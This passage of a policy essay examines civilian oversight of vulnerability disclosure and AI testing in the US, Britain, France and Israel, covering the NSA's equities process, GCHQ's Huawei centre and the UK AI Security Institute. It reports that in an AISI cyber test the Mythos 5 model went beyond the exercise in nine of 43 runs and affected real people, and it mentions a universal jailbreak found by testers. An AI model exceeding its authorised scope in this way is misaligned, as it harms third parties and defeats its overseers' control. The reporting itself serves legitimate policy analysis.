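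Under the 2017 charter, members consider how widely people use the product, how likely an adversary is to find the flaw, how much damage it could do and whether the maker can fix it. They weigh these factors against the flaw's value for intelligence, law enforcement and military operations, and whether agencies could get the same results another way. They also consider the effects on American companies and on relations with other countries. The charter gives priority to the public's interest in secure systems unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw.

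The NSA runs the secretariat, which circulates the submissions and keeps the records. This clerical job doesn't give the agency extra votes. But the NSA is also one of the main finders of flaws, so it often writes the description, makes the recommendation, supplies the experts and then administers the case.

The early history gives some reason to worry about this. Michael Daniel, Obama's cybersecurity adviser, told Zetter that the agencies didn't follow the process between 2010 and 2013. It was meant to weigh the interests of many agencies, but the NSA was reviewing flaws by itself, and its decisions weren't reaching the National Security Council. The public didn't learn of the process until 2014, when officials revealed it while denying a news report that the NSA had secretly exploited Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software.

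### The figures for 2023

The government has long said that it discloses more than 90% of the flaws that go through the process, but for years it did not release the underlying numbers. The first numbers appeared in the *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, a single page from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates American spy agencies. Senator Ron Wyden published it around the start of 2025.

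| Fiscal year 2023 | Number |
|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed to makers or the public | 39 |
| Of these, flaws new to the process | 29 |
| Of these, flaws the board had kept secret in earlier years | 10 |
| Disclosed flaws that makers then fixed | Unknown, because the intelligence agencies don't collect this |
| Flaws reviewed in total | Not published |
| Flaws kept secret | Not published |
| Flaws exempt from review | Not published |
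| Split votes and appeals | Not published |

Without the total, the figure of 39 could fit almost any policy. If the 29 new flaws were 90% of those that came up for the first time that year, the board kept about three, but if they were half, it kept 29. Even the total would leave out exempt flaws, such as those an agency buys under a non-disclosure agreement or gets from a foreign government under certain agreements.

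A simple count also treats every flaw as equal, although a hole in Windows matters far more than one in a program with 200 users. It hides delay too, because a flaw that the NSA exploited for seven years and disclosed only after another country had found it counts the same as one it reported within a week. Seven years is plausible, since Zetter cites a 2017 RAND study in which one set of flaws available to the government typically lasted at least that long.

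Congress sees more than the public does, because the law requires that the intelligence committees receive a classified report each year on how many flaws agencies submitted, excluded and disclosed. Wyden's office told Zetter that this isn't enough for proper oversight, and an aide said the public can't tell how often "offensive agencies" outvote "defensive agencies". The law also requires a public appendix for each year from 2018, but by early 2025 the government had released only the one for 2023.

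Those reports are the only part of the process that Congress has put into law. A president can change the rest, as long as he tells the intelligence committees. Jason Healey, a cyber policy scholar at Columbia University, described the process to Zetter as one of the few places where the White House could "set the dial" between defence and offence. This gives civilians real control over the general policy, since a president can choose that balance without understanding any particular flaw. He has much less control over individual cases, which depend on how dangerous the agencies think each flaw is.

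### The user of a flaw as the judge of its danger

The NSA usually has the best information for judging how dangerous a flaw is, because it knows how to exploit the flaw and may know what other countries' hackers can do. But a high estimate of the danger would strengthen the case for disclosing the flaw, so if the NSA wants to keep it secret, it has a reason to tell the board that nobody else is likely to find it, and the other members can't easily show otherwise.

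Even honest estimates are uncertain. Katie Moussouris, a former security strategist at Microsoft, told Zetter that there is no reliable formula for this kind of risk. Microsoft often doesn't know how many medical devices or banking machines contain a piece of its code. With so little evidence, an agency can favour the answer it prefers without anyone lying.

The best-known failure involved a flaw in Windows that the NSA had exploited for years with a tool called EternalBlue. In 2017, after the NSA lost control of the tool, Microsoft issued a fix. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers then published the tool online, and weeks later the WannaCry attack used it to disable computers whose owners hadn't installed the fix, including many in British hospitals. Even a careful estimate of how hard the flaw was to discover would not have accounted for this danger, because the attackers could use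 the NSA's tool without discovering the flaw themselves.

The NSA also has a defensive mission. It oversees the security of the government's most sensitive systems, so it suffers too if an adversary finds a flaw that those systems share. Healey and Daniel (2026) recall in *After the Flood* that some flaws were so dangerous that the NSA's own hackers wanted to disclose them. A defender who never breaks into systems might not have recognised the danger. That is the best argument for keeping both missions in one agency, although some countries, such as France, put their main cyber defenders outside the intelligence services.

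How well the vulnerability review works depends partly on who inside the NSA gets heard. In 2016 the agency merged its defensive branch with its signals-intelligence branch, nearly the opposite of what Obama's review group had recommended, and in 2019 it set up a separate cybersecurity directorate again. The dual hat complicates the vulnerability review because the NSA and Cyber Command both take part and the same officer leads them. If both recommend keeping a flaw secret, the other members may be getting only one independent opinion from two organisations.

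### When AI models find the flaws

The Vulnerabilities Equities Process is suited to times when software flaws are scarce enough for a committee to discuss one by one, but by 2026 AI models were finding them in bulk. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to its Mythos model to find and fix software flaws. Anthropic reported more than 23,000 findings, of which only 126 had led to entries in the public catalogue of known flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. The rest may include duplicates and trivial bugs, as well as flaws that nobody has had time to check or fix.

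The same article reports a study by VulnCheck, a security company, which found that attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 published flaws it credited to AI-assisted discovery. That is 1.3%, about the same rate as for flaws in general. So flaws that AI finds don't seem unusually dangerous, but there will be many more of them.

Flaws that the NSA finds should generally go through the government's process, though flaws that companies find for themselves don't. The agency has been using Mythos experimentally to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well it can find weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, DiMolfetta reports. Cyber Command's budget request for using AI in cyber operations rose from $5 million for fiscal 2026 to $138 million for fiscal 2027, according to Matishak (2026), in *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top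 AI role*.

If government agencies found a twentieth as many flaws in a year as Glasswing reported, the board would have about 1,150 to consider, or between four and five every working day, and couldn't debate each one. In 2023 it disclosed 39. Healey and Daniel argue that the process must change to handle the coming increase, and Rapid7, a security company, has also called for an update.

The board could start approving general rules, such as one requiring agencies to disclose any flaw in hospital equipment within a week. An elected leader could approve such a rule in advance, just as they could approve the danger threshold for an AI model. The risk is that the NSA would sort the flaws into categories itself, and the board would see only those the agency considered difficult. That would be uncomfortably close to what happened between 2010 and 2013.

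AI also affects the case for keeping flaws secret. Keeping a flaw secret makes most sense when nobody else is likely to find it, but if one company's model can find it in an afternoon, a rival's model may find it soon afterwards. On the other hand, if a program contains hundreds of similar flaws, fixing one does little to keep attackers out, and disclosure can help attackers when users are slow to install the fix. The risk that others will find the flaw seems to outweigh these concerns for widely used software, because so many people will be using models to search the same code. Congress could check this by asking how many of the flaws the government kept secret later turned up in the public catalogue, and how quickly.

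*Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the abstract of an article by the cyber policy expert Melissa Hathaway, who sees growing tension between offensive and defensive interests. She wants governments, software makers and infrastructure operators to coordinate the disclosure and repair of vulnerabilities, nationally and internationally. The administration took a step in this direction in July 2026 when it launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for sharing AI-found flaws among government agencies, infrastructure companies and open-source developers. The Treasury was responsible for setting it up but had to consult the NSA's director, among others (Inside Privacy, *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*).

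In Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), experts say the government oversold Gold Eagle, though it might help organisations decide what to fix first. The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) opposes all state-managed clearinghouses, warning of groupthink among security officials, and prefers decentralised disclosure led by AI companies. A company that reports an unfixed flaw to the government would want to know whether the NSA may use it before it is fixed. A civilian department running the clearinghouse could answer that only if it controlled what the NSA did with the reports.

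The NSA's director also decides which AI models count as covered frontier models under Executive Order 14409. The NSA has a reason to play down the danger of a flaw it wants to keep, but it might also have a reason to play up the danger of a model that could help thousands of companies find and fix the flaws it relies on. Either would prolong its access to other countries' networks. No evidence shows that it has judged a model this way, but civilians who know how an agency might be biased can at least ask for a second opinion in those cases.

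## Britain: GCHQ, Huawei equipment and the AI Security Institute

GCHQ has much the same conflict of interest as the NSA, because its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), opened in 2016, advises British ministers and companies on defending their networks. Britain has twice drawn on GCHQ to judge foreign technology. GCHQ led the oversight of telephone equipment from Huawei, a Chinese company, and later supplied an interim director to AISI, which tests mostly American models.

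### Huawei pays for its own inspectors

BT, Britain's largest telecoms company, told officials in 2003 that Huawei wanted to supply its new national network, and signed a contract with Huawei in 2005. The Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees GCHQ and the other intelligence agencies for Parliament, reported in *Foreign involvement in the Critical National Infrastructure* (2013) that officials did not tell ministers until 2006. Before then, ministers couldn't have overruled anyone, however much they knew about telecoms equipment, because they didn't know there was a decision to make.

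In 2010 Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement with the government. Engineers there looked for flaws in the equipment Huawei sold to British operators and in its source code. Huawei employed the engineers, but they had to pass Developed Vetting, a government security clearance. This arrangement let Huawei keep its code on its own premises and allowed GCHQ to share its concerns with cleared engineers.

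The committee thought this arrangement was far too lenient on Huawei. Information Age's *MPs unconvinced by Huawei’s cyber security unit, “the Cell”* quotes its view that a "self-policing arrangement" was unlikely to provide enough assurance, or to appear to. The committee wanted GCHQ employees to do the work. Failing that, it wanted GCHQ to audit the centre and the government to help choose its staff.

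The UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013) describes a review of the centre by the prime minister's National Security Adviser. The engineers stayed on Huawei's payroll because this gave them full access to the company's code and designers. GCHQ was given a leading role in appointing the senior staff, and the review proposed an oversight board.

The board started work in 2014 under Ciaran Martin, then GCHQ's head of cyber security and later the first chief executive of the NCSC. A Huawei executive was his deputy, and the other members came from government departments and telecoms operators. Each year the board advised the National Security Adviser on whether the centre was keeping the risks under control, and from 2015 it published its reports.

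Accountants from Ernst & Young checked every year that the centre could work independently of Huawei's headquarters, but nobody did a similar check on GCHQ. GCHQ guided the centre's technical work, chaired the board that assessed the results, and advised ministers on what to do about them. It had also supported the arrangement from the start, which gave it some reason to report that all was well, as it did for the first few years.

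### What "limited assurance" meant

In its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016), the HCSEC Oversight Board said that the centre had done its job and that the risks to national security had been "sufficiently mitigated". In 2018 the board no longer gave as strong an assurance.

| Report | What the board told the National Security Adviser | Main problem |
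|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Risks "sufficiently mitigated" | None serious enough to change the verdict |
| July 2018 | Only limited assurance that all risks had been dealt with | Shortcomings in how Huawei built its software |
| March 2019 | Only limited assurance that all risks could be dealt with in the long term | "Serious and systematic defects" in its engineering |
| October 2020 | Limited assurance again | Little progress on the defects found earlier |

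The HCSEC Oversight Board meant that it could not vouch for the safety of the networks. It was not saying that it had caught Huawei spying or that operators had to remove the equipment. In its *2017 Annual Report*, published in July 2018, the board doubted whether Britain had dealt with the risks, and by March 2019 it doubted whether Britain could deal with them in the long run.

One problem in 2018 was that the centre's engineers couldn't be sure the source code they were inspecting matched the software in the network. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer turns it into a binary, which the equipment runs. To confirm that the two match, an inspector builds a binary from the source code and compares it with the one in the network. Huawei's build process was so inconsistent that the centre often couldn't do this. Its engineers might spend months searching source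 code that differed from the software in use.

The board's *2018 Annual Report*, published in March 2019, records that the centre found several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues in a year. One version of the software for a 4G base station contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four different versions. Whenever someone discovered a flaw in OpenSSL, Huawei would have had to find and repair every affected copy. A later version of the software had only six full copies, so the company could improve when pressed. But the engineers also counted more than 600 uses of risky memory-copying functions, about 11% of all memory-copying calls, in code where Huawei's own rules required safer ones.

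Huawei had promised to spend $2 billion on better engineering, but the board had seen no plan that gave it confidence. The centre found more vulnerabilities in the year covered by the 2020 report than in the year before, partly because its engineers had got better at looking for them. Ernst & Young again had no major concerns about their independence, according to Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report*. Computer Weekly's *NCSC sees no ‘significant improvement’ in Huawei’s overall security practices* reports that the NCSC still considered the risks manageable.

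Both sides of the argument about China could use these reports. According to Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019), the board did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects, and incompetence does seem the likelier explanation for 70 copies of a library. Huawei's rotating chairman, Guo Ping, went much further, saying that the 2019 report confirmed that the equipment had no back doors (Huawei, 2019). The report couldn't have confirmed this, because an inspector who can't match the source code to the binary can't rule out a back door in the binary.

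The board told ministers either that the risks were under control or that it couldn't be sure they were, a verdict about as coarse as the messages in Crawford and Sobel's model. But it also published its reasons. A software engineer at a rival company or a university could read about the 70 copies and judge, without a security clearance, whether GCHQ was being fair. It helped that the reports described bad engineering in general terms, which gave attackers little to work with.

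Like the NSA, GCHQ had a possible reason to keep some flaws secret, because Huawei sold similar equipment in many countries. GCHQ's published criticism pushed Huawei to clean up its code, which probably made those flaws less useful. That counts in GCHQ's favour, although outsiders can't know whether it kept particular flaws secret.

### Two decisions in 2020

On 28 January 2020 Boris Johnson's government let operators keep using Huawei equipment in their new 5G networks, within limits. They had to keep it out of the network core, which manages connections and routes traffic, and away from sensitive sites, and it could make up no more than 35% of the rest. These limits came from the NCSC, which published a summary of its analysis the same day. The NCSC classed Huawei as a high-risk supplier, partly because of the centre's findings, but it also worried about depending on the two remaining large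 suppliers, Nokia and Ericsson.

The Trump administration had pressed for a complete ban, and many Conservative MPs agreed. Nearly 40 of them voted against their own government in March. In May the United States tightened its sanctions so that Huawei could no longer get chips made with American technology. The NCSC concluded that Huawei would have to redesign its products around unfamiliar parts, and that the agency could no longer be confident of managing the risk.

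On 14 July ministers banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and told them to remove what they had by the end of 2027. Oliver Dowden, the minister responsible, told the Commons that the restrictions would delay 5G by two to three years in total and cost up to £2 billion.

Ministers followed the NCSC's advice both times, but the centre's findings can't explain why they reached opposite decisions. The board was giving only limited assurance both in January, when ministers let Huawei stay, and in July, when they decided to remove it. The difference in July was the American sanctions, which created a real technical problem and also gave ministers a respectable reason to do what Washington and their own backbenchers wanted. It is hard to tell from outside whether the technical problem or the political pressure mattered more.

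The Huawei decision is a weaker test of civilian control than Truman's refusal to give up the atomic bombs, because ministers did not have to overrule the experts. They still had a choice to make. The NCSC assessed the risk of each option, and ministers had to weigh that risk against cost, delay and the effect on an alliance, none of which GCHQ is especially qualified to judge. Because the NCSC had published its reasoning, MPs who disagreed could argue about the evidence as well as the decision.

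The government had no specific legal power to order telecoms companies to remove a supplier, so Parliament created one in the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021. Ministers used it in October 2022 to make the 2027 deadline binding.

### A civilian institute with links to GCHQ

AISI began with politicians and companies, and GCHQ had no obvious part in its founding. In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street. He recalled that the pace of development had surprised "even them", according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). His government set up a Foundation Model Taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute that November at a summit at Bletchley Park, the wartime base of British codebreakers.

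In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the science secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would no longer look at bias or freedom of speech. It gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, and was to work more closely with the NCSC and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research arm. Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* reports that the announcement followed controversy over whether the government was losing interest in AI safety. Britain had just joined the United States in refusing to sign an international declaration on AI.

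The institute's work still extended beyond human attackers after it was renamed. In a letter to Parliament, Kyle cited a warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them.

Adam Beaumont joined the AI Security Institute (AISI) from GCHQ as interim director in September 2025. AISI confirmed this about a month later, after a journalist asked, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. It was odd for a civilian body not to announce the appointment, which was not improper but was bound to raise questions about the institute's independence.

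Most of this structure changed in July 2026, when Andy Burnham's new government abolished the science ministry and moved AI policy to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister (MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026)). AISI moved there too, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition*. This puts the institute closer to the prime minister, who would take the most important decisions. It may also distract the staff for a while, because such changes "cost time and energy", as the Institute for Government, a think tank, warned about the ministry's break-up.

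Beaumont went back to GCHQ in August. His successor, Henry de Zoete, is a technology entrepreneur and former government adviser who helped set up AISI, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). Nate Burnikell, who had been head of safety at the original taskforce, became chief strategy officer. His UK Government biography, *Nate Burnikell*, lists a career in civilian departments. In September Jade Leung, who had been the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, became its vice-chair and security adviser to a new AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026)). So as of late 2026, civilians from outside the intelligence agencies lead the institute.

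### What AISI publishes and what its tests change

AISI publishes a lot for a body that works on national security. It has released Inspect, the software it uses to run evaluations. In June 2026 it released more of its research tools and published RealityTest, a benchmark that measures whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked (AI Security Institute). It also reports on trends across frontier models and publishes some results for named models.

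In a 2024 statement of its approach, the institute said it would keep the details of its methods confidential to stop developers gaming the tests. It also said it would publish only selected results, leaving out commercial secrets and information sensitive for national security.

In April 2026 AISI found that Anthropic's Mythos model was substantially better at cyber offence than anything it had tested before. techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) describes how ministers wrote to companies about the threat, and Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, published his own warning. In Britain a civilian institute measured the model's hacking ability and both ministers and the public could learn the main result, whereas the United States has given the same kind of measurement to a classified process.

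On 4 August AISI also disclosed an embarrassing failure in a test of Mythos 5. It had set the model a hacking challenge on a simulated network, with the model's usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately left the internet connected, as was its normal practice, but has since stopped doing so. A tester inside an intelligence agency might have made the same mistake, but the public would have been much less likely to hear about it.

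Developers have changed their products after AISI's tests. Anthropic wrote in September 2025 that government testers had found a universal jailbreak, a method of getting a model to answer almost any forbidden question. The company redesigned its safeguards instead of blocking only that method. OpenAI said the same month that AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse, and that it had fixed several of those weaknesses. OpenAI's published account of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's accounts of Mythos and Fable also list multiple vulnerabilities that AISI found, according to Transformer.

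These were all repairs to safeguards. No company is publicly known to have abandoned a model because of AISI's findings. If the institute thought a model was too dangerous to release even with good safeguards, it could tell the company and the prime minister, but it has no power to stop the release or make either of them act.

AISI can't insist on seeing a model either. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their new models until American officials had tested them. An American official explained that "they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic had reportedly already withheld Mythos 5.1, the first time it had left AISI out of its pre-release tests (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). Ed Davey, leader of the Liberal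 Democrats, asked about the withheld model in the Commons, and Burnham acknowledged that AI posed "risks to national security" (AJ Bell, *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*).

By 11 October the Trump administration had reportedly withdrawn its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Britain got its access back, but another government had taken it away and then restored it. Huawei needed its British customers and had agreed to open its code to keep them. Britain has less to bargain with over AI, unless it is prepared to block a model that British companies want.

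Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to put binding rules on the companies that make the most powerful models, and Ritchie argues in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that the promise is overdue. In a speech on 12 October 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called frontier AI a matter of both national security and "democratic power" (Woollacott, 2026, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). Muncaster (2026) reports in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* that the government plans some changes to legislation and a new way of responding to incidents.

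AISI published its own plans the same day and said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers (AI Security Institute, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, 2026). It has a good reason to avoid becoming a regulator, since companies may be more willing to show it their weaknesses if it can't punish them. The September episode shows the drawback of relying on companies' goodwill.

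### Did GCHQ help the institute or narrow it?

AISI has more influence in its government than CAISI has in Washington, and its security connections may be one reason. Transformer points out that AISI works with the NCSC and contributes to regulators' work. A warning about hacking is more convincing when the head of the NCSC is issuing one too. The NCSC's staff can also help AISI interpret its cyber scores.

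But some of AISI's advantages clearly came from elsewhere. It was testing unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, well before Beaumont arrived. Leung's second job let AISI reach the prime minister directly, without going through GCHQ. It has also had far more money and staff than CAISI.

Others thought the security connection would narrow the institute's purpose. Hersey (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, saw Beaumont's appointment as a further step towards security and defence and away from safety. The clearest narrowing, however, came seven months earlier, when Kyle dropped bias and freedom of speech. People who care about biased AI have good reason to dislike that decision, but a minister made it and announced it publicly, so it is an example of civilian control and poor evidence that GCHQ captured the institute.

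The institute also kept working on dangers that have little to do with spies or hackers, so if security officials wanted it to study only terrorists and foreign states, they did not succeed. RealityTest is about whether ordinary people can tell what they are talking to. In October 2026 AISI published its own investigation of the failures behind the Mythos incident, alongside Anthropic's.

The security links seem to have helped AISI more than they harmed it, mainly in its cyber work, and ministers did most of the narrowing. Beaumont's return to GCHQ leaves one reasonable worry. An official who expects to go back to an agency has a motive not to embarrass it. Suppose AISI found that a new model could easily discover a flaw that GCHQ was using against a foreign government. The director would have to decide how much to tell the developer, and having come from GCHQ could affect that decision.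 Outsiders would probably never learn of it. There is no evidence that this has happened.

### Which committee can look?

The Intelligence and Security Committee, which has nine members from both Houses of Parliament, can examine GCHQ, including the NCSC, and its members see classified material. The prime minister nominates them and Parliament appoints them. The prime minister can require the committee to remove sensitive passages from a report before publishing it, and ministers can refuse to give it some information. Even so, the committee found out about the three-year silence over BT's contract.

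The law that sets out the committee's job names the three main intelligence agencies but not AISI. It lets the prime minister and the committee add other security work through a written memorandum. In recent years the committee has complained that governments gave security work, including telecoms security and the screening of foreign investment, to ordinary departments without adding it to the memorandum. The government replied that the ordinary select committees, which question each department, could oversee that work.

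Those committees can hold public hearings and ask for documents, but their members don't normally have clearances, and ministers decide how far civil servants may answer. In the Commons, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee took the lead on AISI. In May 2024 it said it was worried by suggestions that some developers had not given the institute access to unreleased models, and asked the government to name any that had refused. It had also made sensible use of expert evidence on Huawei in July 2019, when it found no technical grounds for banning the company completely but said there might be geopolitical or ethical ones.

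| Committee | What it can examine | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence and Security Committee | GCHQ and the NCSC, with classified evidence | AISI's own work, unless the memorandum covers it |
| Science, Innovation and Technology Committee | AISI's public work, staffing and access to models | Classified evidence, and it lost its ministry in July 2026 |
| Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee | The Cabinet Office, AISI's new home | Classified evidence |

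If the NCSC wrote some hacking tasks and AISI ran them on a model, the intelligence committee could ask about the tasks and a select committee could ask about the institute, but neither could be sure of following the test from the choice of tasks to the advice that reached the minister. The prime minister and the intelligence committee could close much of this gap without a new law by adding AISI's classified work to the memorandum.

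Even unclassified oversight has been slow. In July 2026 the Commons Business and Trade Committee asked to meet AISI for an inquiry into AI and work. Its chair complained in a letter to de Zoete that the request "went unconfirmed" for almost two months (Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). AISI then offered a date when Parliament would be in recess. The institute was changing its director and its department at the time, which may explain the delay. But if the committee struggles to arrange a meeting with AISI, it is unlikely to settle a technical dispute with it quickly.

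On 29 November de Zoete and Burnikell wrote directly to Burnham, and Downing Street published their four-page letter the next day (AI Security Institute (2026)). They warned that AI was advancing faster and that people might lose control of it, according to a Danish newspaper report, *De ved mest om AI-sikkerhed i verden* (Fischer-Nielsen (2026)). The warning reached the prime minister and then the public within about a day, whereas officials had taken three years to tell ministers about Huawei. MPs can now question Burnham about his plans. But some of the evidence behind the letter is probably commercially secret or classified, and no committee clearly has both the clearance to see it all and the right to ask AISI for it.

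## France and Israel: building cyber and AI bodies outside the intelligence services

France and Israel put their cyber defence agencies under the prime minister, outside the intelligence services. Britain put its agency inside GCHQ, so that people who break into networks could advise people who protect them. An agency outside the intelligence services has no foreign spying operation to protect, so it has less reason than the NSA to keep a software flaw secret. But it may know less about what foreign hackers are doing, because it depends on the intelligence services to share what they learn.

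### How France separates defence from offence

France founded its cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, in 2009. ANSSI protects government networks, sets security rules for essential companies and helps organisations recover from attacks. It doesn't spy on or attack foreign networks, which is the work of the DGSE (the foreign intelligence service) and the armed forces' cyber command, both under the armed forces ministry. ANSSI belongs to the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN), which coordinates security policy for the prime minister.

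If ANSSI finds a flaw in a widely used firewall, its staff lose nothing by telling the maker. If the DGSE would rather exploit the flaw, it has to argue with a separate agency, and the prime minister may have to settle the dispute. France has therefore kept the kind of rivalry that the American dual hat removes, and that rivalry can alert civilians to the choice between disclosing a flaw and exploiting it. This works only for flaws that ANSSI knows about, because the DGSE could find one itself and say nothing.

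A crisis coordination centre also brings ANSSI together with the intelligence services and the military, and people move between these bodies. ANSSI's first director, Patrick Pailloux, left in 2014 to become the DGSE's technical director.

### INESIA

The French government announced its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) on 31 January 2025, shortly before Paris hosted an international AI summit. The SGDSN leads INESIA together with the DGE, the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise. INESIA has four members, none of which is an intelligence agency: ANSSI; Inria, the national computer science institute; PEReN, a government team that helps regulators analyse digital platforms; and LNE, the national measurement and testing laboratory. LNE (2025) says it has carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems, including language, image and robotics systems.

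The government set up INESIA without creating a new legal structure, according to Campus France, so it is closer to a partnership than to an agency. One of its members would probably have to hire specialists or sign testing agreements with AI companies on its behalf. It has support from France 2030, a state investment programme, but unlike AISI it doesn't seem to have its own budget. The think tank Institut Montaigne had called for something stronger, a French AI authority that would rigorously assess the performance and risks of the most advanced systems, with an evaluation centre as a first step. INESIA resembles the centre more than the authority.

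INESIA's members have published work on AI security under their own names. In February 2025 ANSSI released an analysis of the cyber risks to AI systems. The other three members co-signed it, as did the data protection regulator, the defence ministry's AI agency and 19 foreign partners. In September ANSSI (2025) reported on a crisis exercise meant to spread good practice for handling attacks on AI systems and to bring AI specialists and security experts together.

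Both documents are about protecting AI from attackers, which suits a defensive agency. Measuring how much a model could help an attacker is a different job and requires more knowledge of offence. ANSSI's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* acknowledges that AI can help attackers automate their work. But INESIA isn't publicly known for any result comparable to AISI's finding about Mythos, so the French arrangement has not yet been tried in public on the hardest part of AI testing.

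### Is the SGDSN civilian?

The SGDSN clearly provides civilian leadership by Kohn's definition, because it works for a prime minister who answers to parliament and neither commands troops nor runs spies. It less clearly qualifies if civilian control means that a body outside defence runs the tests, because it prepares the meetings of the president's defence council and oversees the rules on classified information. An office with these duties may treat a worrying test result more as a secret than as public information.

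The SGDSN also works with the armed forces ministry. At an Assemblée nationale hearing, a minister listed the SGDSN, ANSSI and the DGE among the bodies contributing to a review of national strategy under Sébastien Lecornu, then the armed forces minister. This coordination is normal, but it means INESIA's leaders have working ties to the defence establishment.

The DGE's role matters more than its place in the organisation chart suggests, because an economy ministry can estimate what the country would lose by blocking a model. The ministry also has its own bias, since its job is to help French businesses, including Mistral, a leading AI developer. If the DGE and the SGDSN disagreed about a model, the prime minister would hear both views. But both offices serve the government, so the arrangement does little to protect a tester whose findings the government dislikes.

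### Israel builds a civilian body by decree

Israel's cabinet created a National Cyber Bureau in the prime minister's office in August 2011, to advise on policy and coordinate the government's work. In February 2015 it added a National Cyber Defense Authority to prevent attacks and respond to them as they happened, including attacks on private companies. The two merged in 2018 to form the National Cyber Directorate. The 2011 resolution excluded the security agencies from the bureau's remit and left the two sides to settle their relations by mutual agreement (Chachko 2017, *Cyber Reform in Israel at an Impasse*).

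Ministers can adopt such resolutions without a vote in the Knesset, Israel's parliament. An outgoing government made the 2015 decision. Lawyers and data security experts first objected that it would give a civilian body too much power with too little oversight. Al-Monitor (2015) quotes their complaint that the decision lacked "a civil mechanism for inspection and control".

The directorate also drew on people from those agencies. Yigal Unna, its first head after the merger, came from the Shin Bet, the domestic security service, and his successor, Gaby Portnoy, came from military intelligence. Two careers don't show where the rest of the staff trained, but a civilian cyber agency would struggle to hire without military intelligence veterans, because Israel conscripts most of its young people and military intelligence picks many of the most talented programmers among them. Feaver's doubt about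 whether Mattis could become fully civilian also applies to people hired from these agencies.

### The 2017 letter

The new authority and the security agencies fought for years, so shared backgrounds were not enough to make the authority defer to them. A Knesset subcommittee reported in August 2016 on their disagreements and turf wars, though relations had improved somewhat after the authority and the Shin Bet signed a memorandum that June.

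In April 2017 Channel 2 revealed a letter to Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and his ministers objecting to a draft cyber law. Ynet's *Senior security officials oppose establishment of cyber bureau* names the signatories as Yossi Cohen, head of the Mossad, the foreign intelligence service; Nadav Argaman, head of the Shin Bet; Yair Golan, the army's deputy chief of staff; and Udi Adam, director general of the Defence Ministry. They wrote that the draft ignored their existing powers and gave the cyber authority extensive powers without clearly defining its purpose. According to BICOM, they feared the law would limit their cyber units' ability to stop attacks and fight terrorism. Israel National News reports that they also said the government had promised to set up the authority in full coordination with them.

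The dispute was largely about who would be in charge during an attack inside Israel. The Shin Bet had been responsible for protecting critical computer systems, such as those running the power grid. The 2015 resolution stated that it did not reduce the Shin Bet's legal powers, but it also called for a plan to move this responsibility to the new authority. The Knesset made the transfer in 2016 through a temporary amendment. If foreign hackers then broke into a power company, the authority might want to remove them at once, while the Shin Bet might want to watch them to find out who they were. Both aims are reasonable, and the resolution didn't specify which took priority.

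Writing to the cabinet was a proper way for the chiefs to object. The leak also put public pressure on ministers, though it isn't known who was behind it. Chachko writes in *Persistent Aggrandizement?* that nobody outside knows how the two sides settled the dispute, but that the agencies were "highly successful" in defending their interests. In a new draft published in June 2018, the government promised to leave the agencies' powers alone.

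### Three attempts at a law

The 2018 draft went no further, because Israel spent a year and a half in political deadlock and then faced the COVID-19 pandemic. Portnoy later told The Jerusalem Post that another reason for the long delay was that the government had to coordinate with all the security bodies, each of which "has its idea of how things should be".

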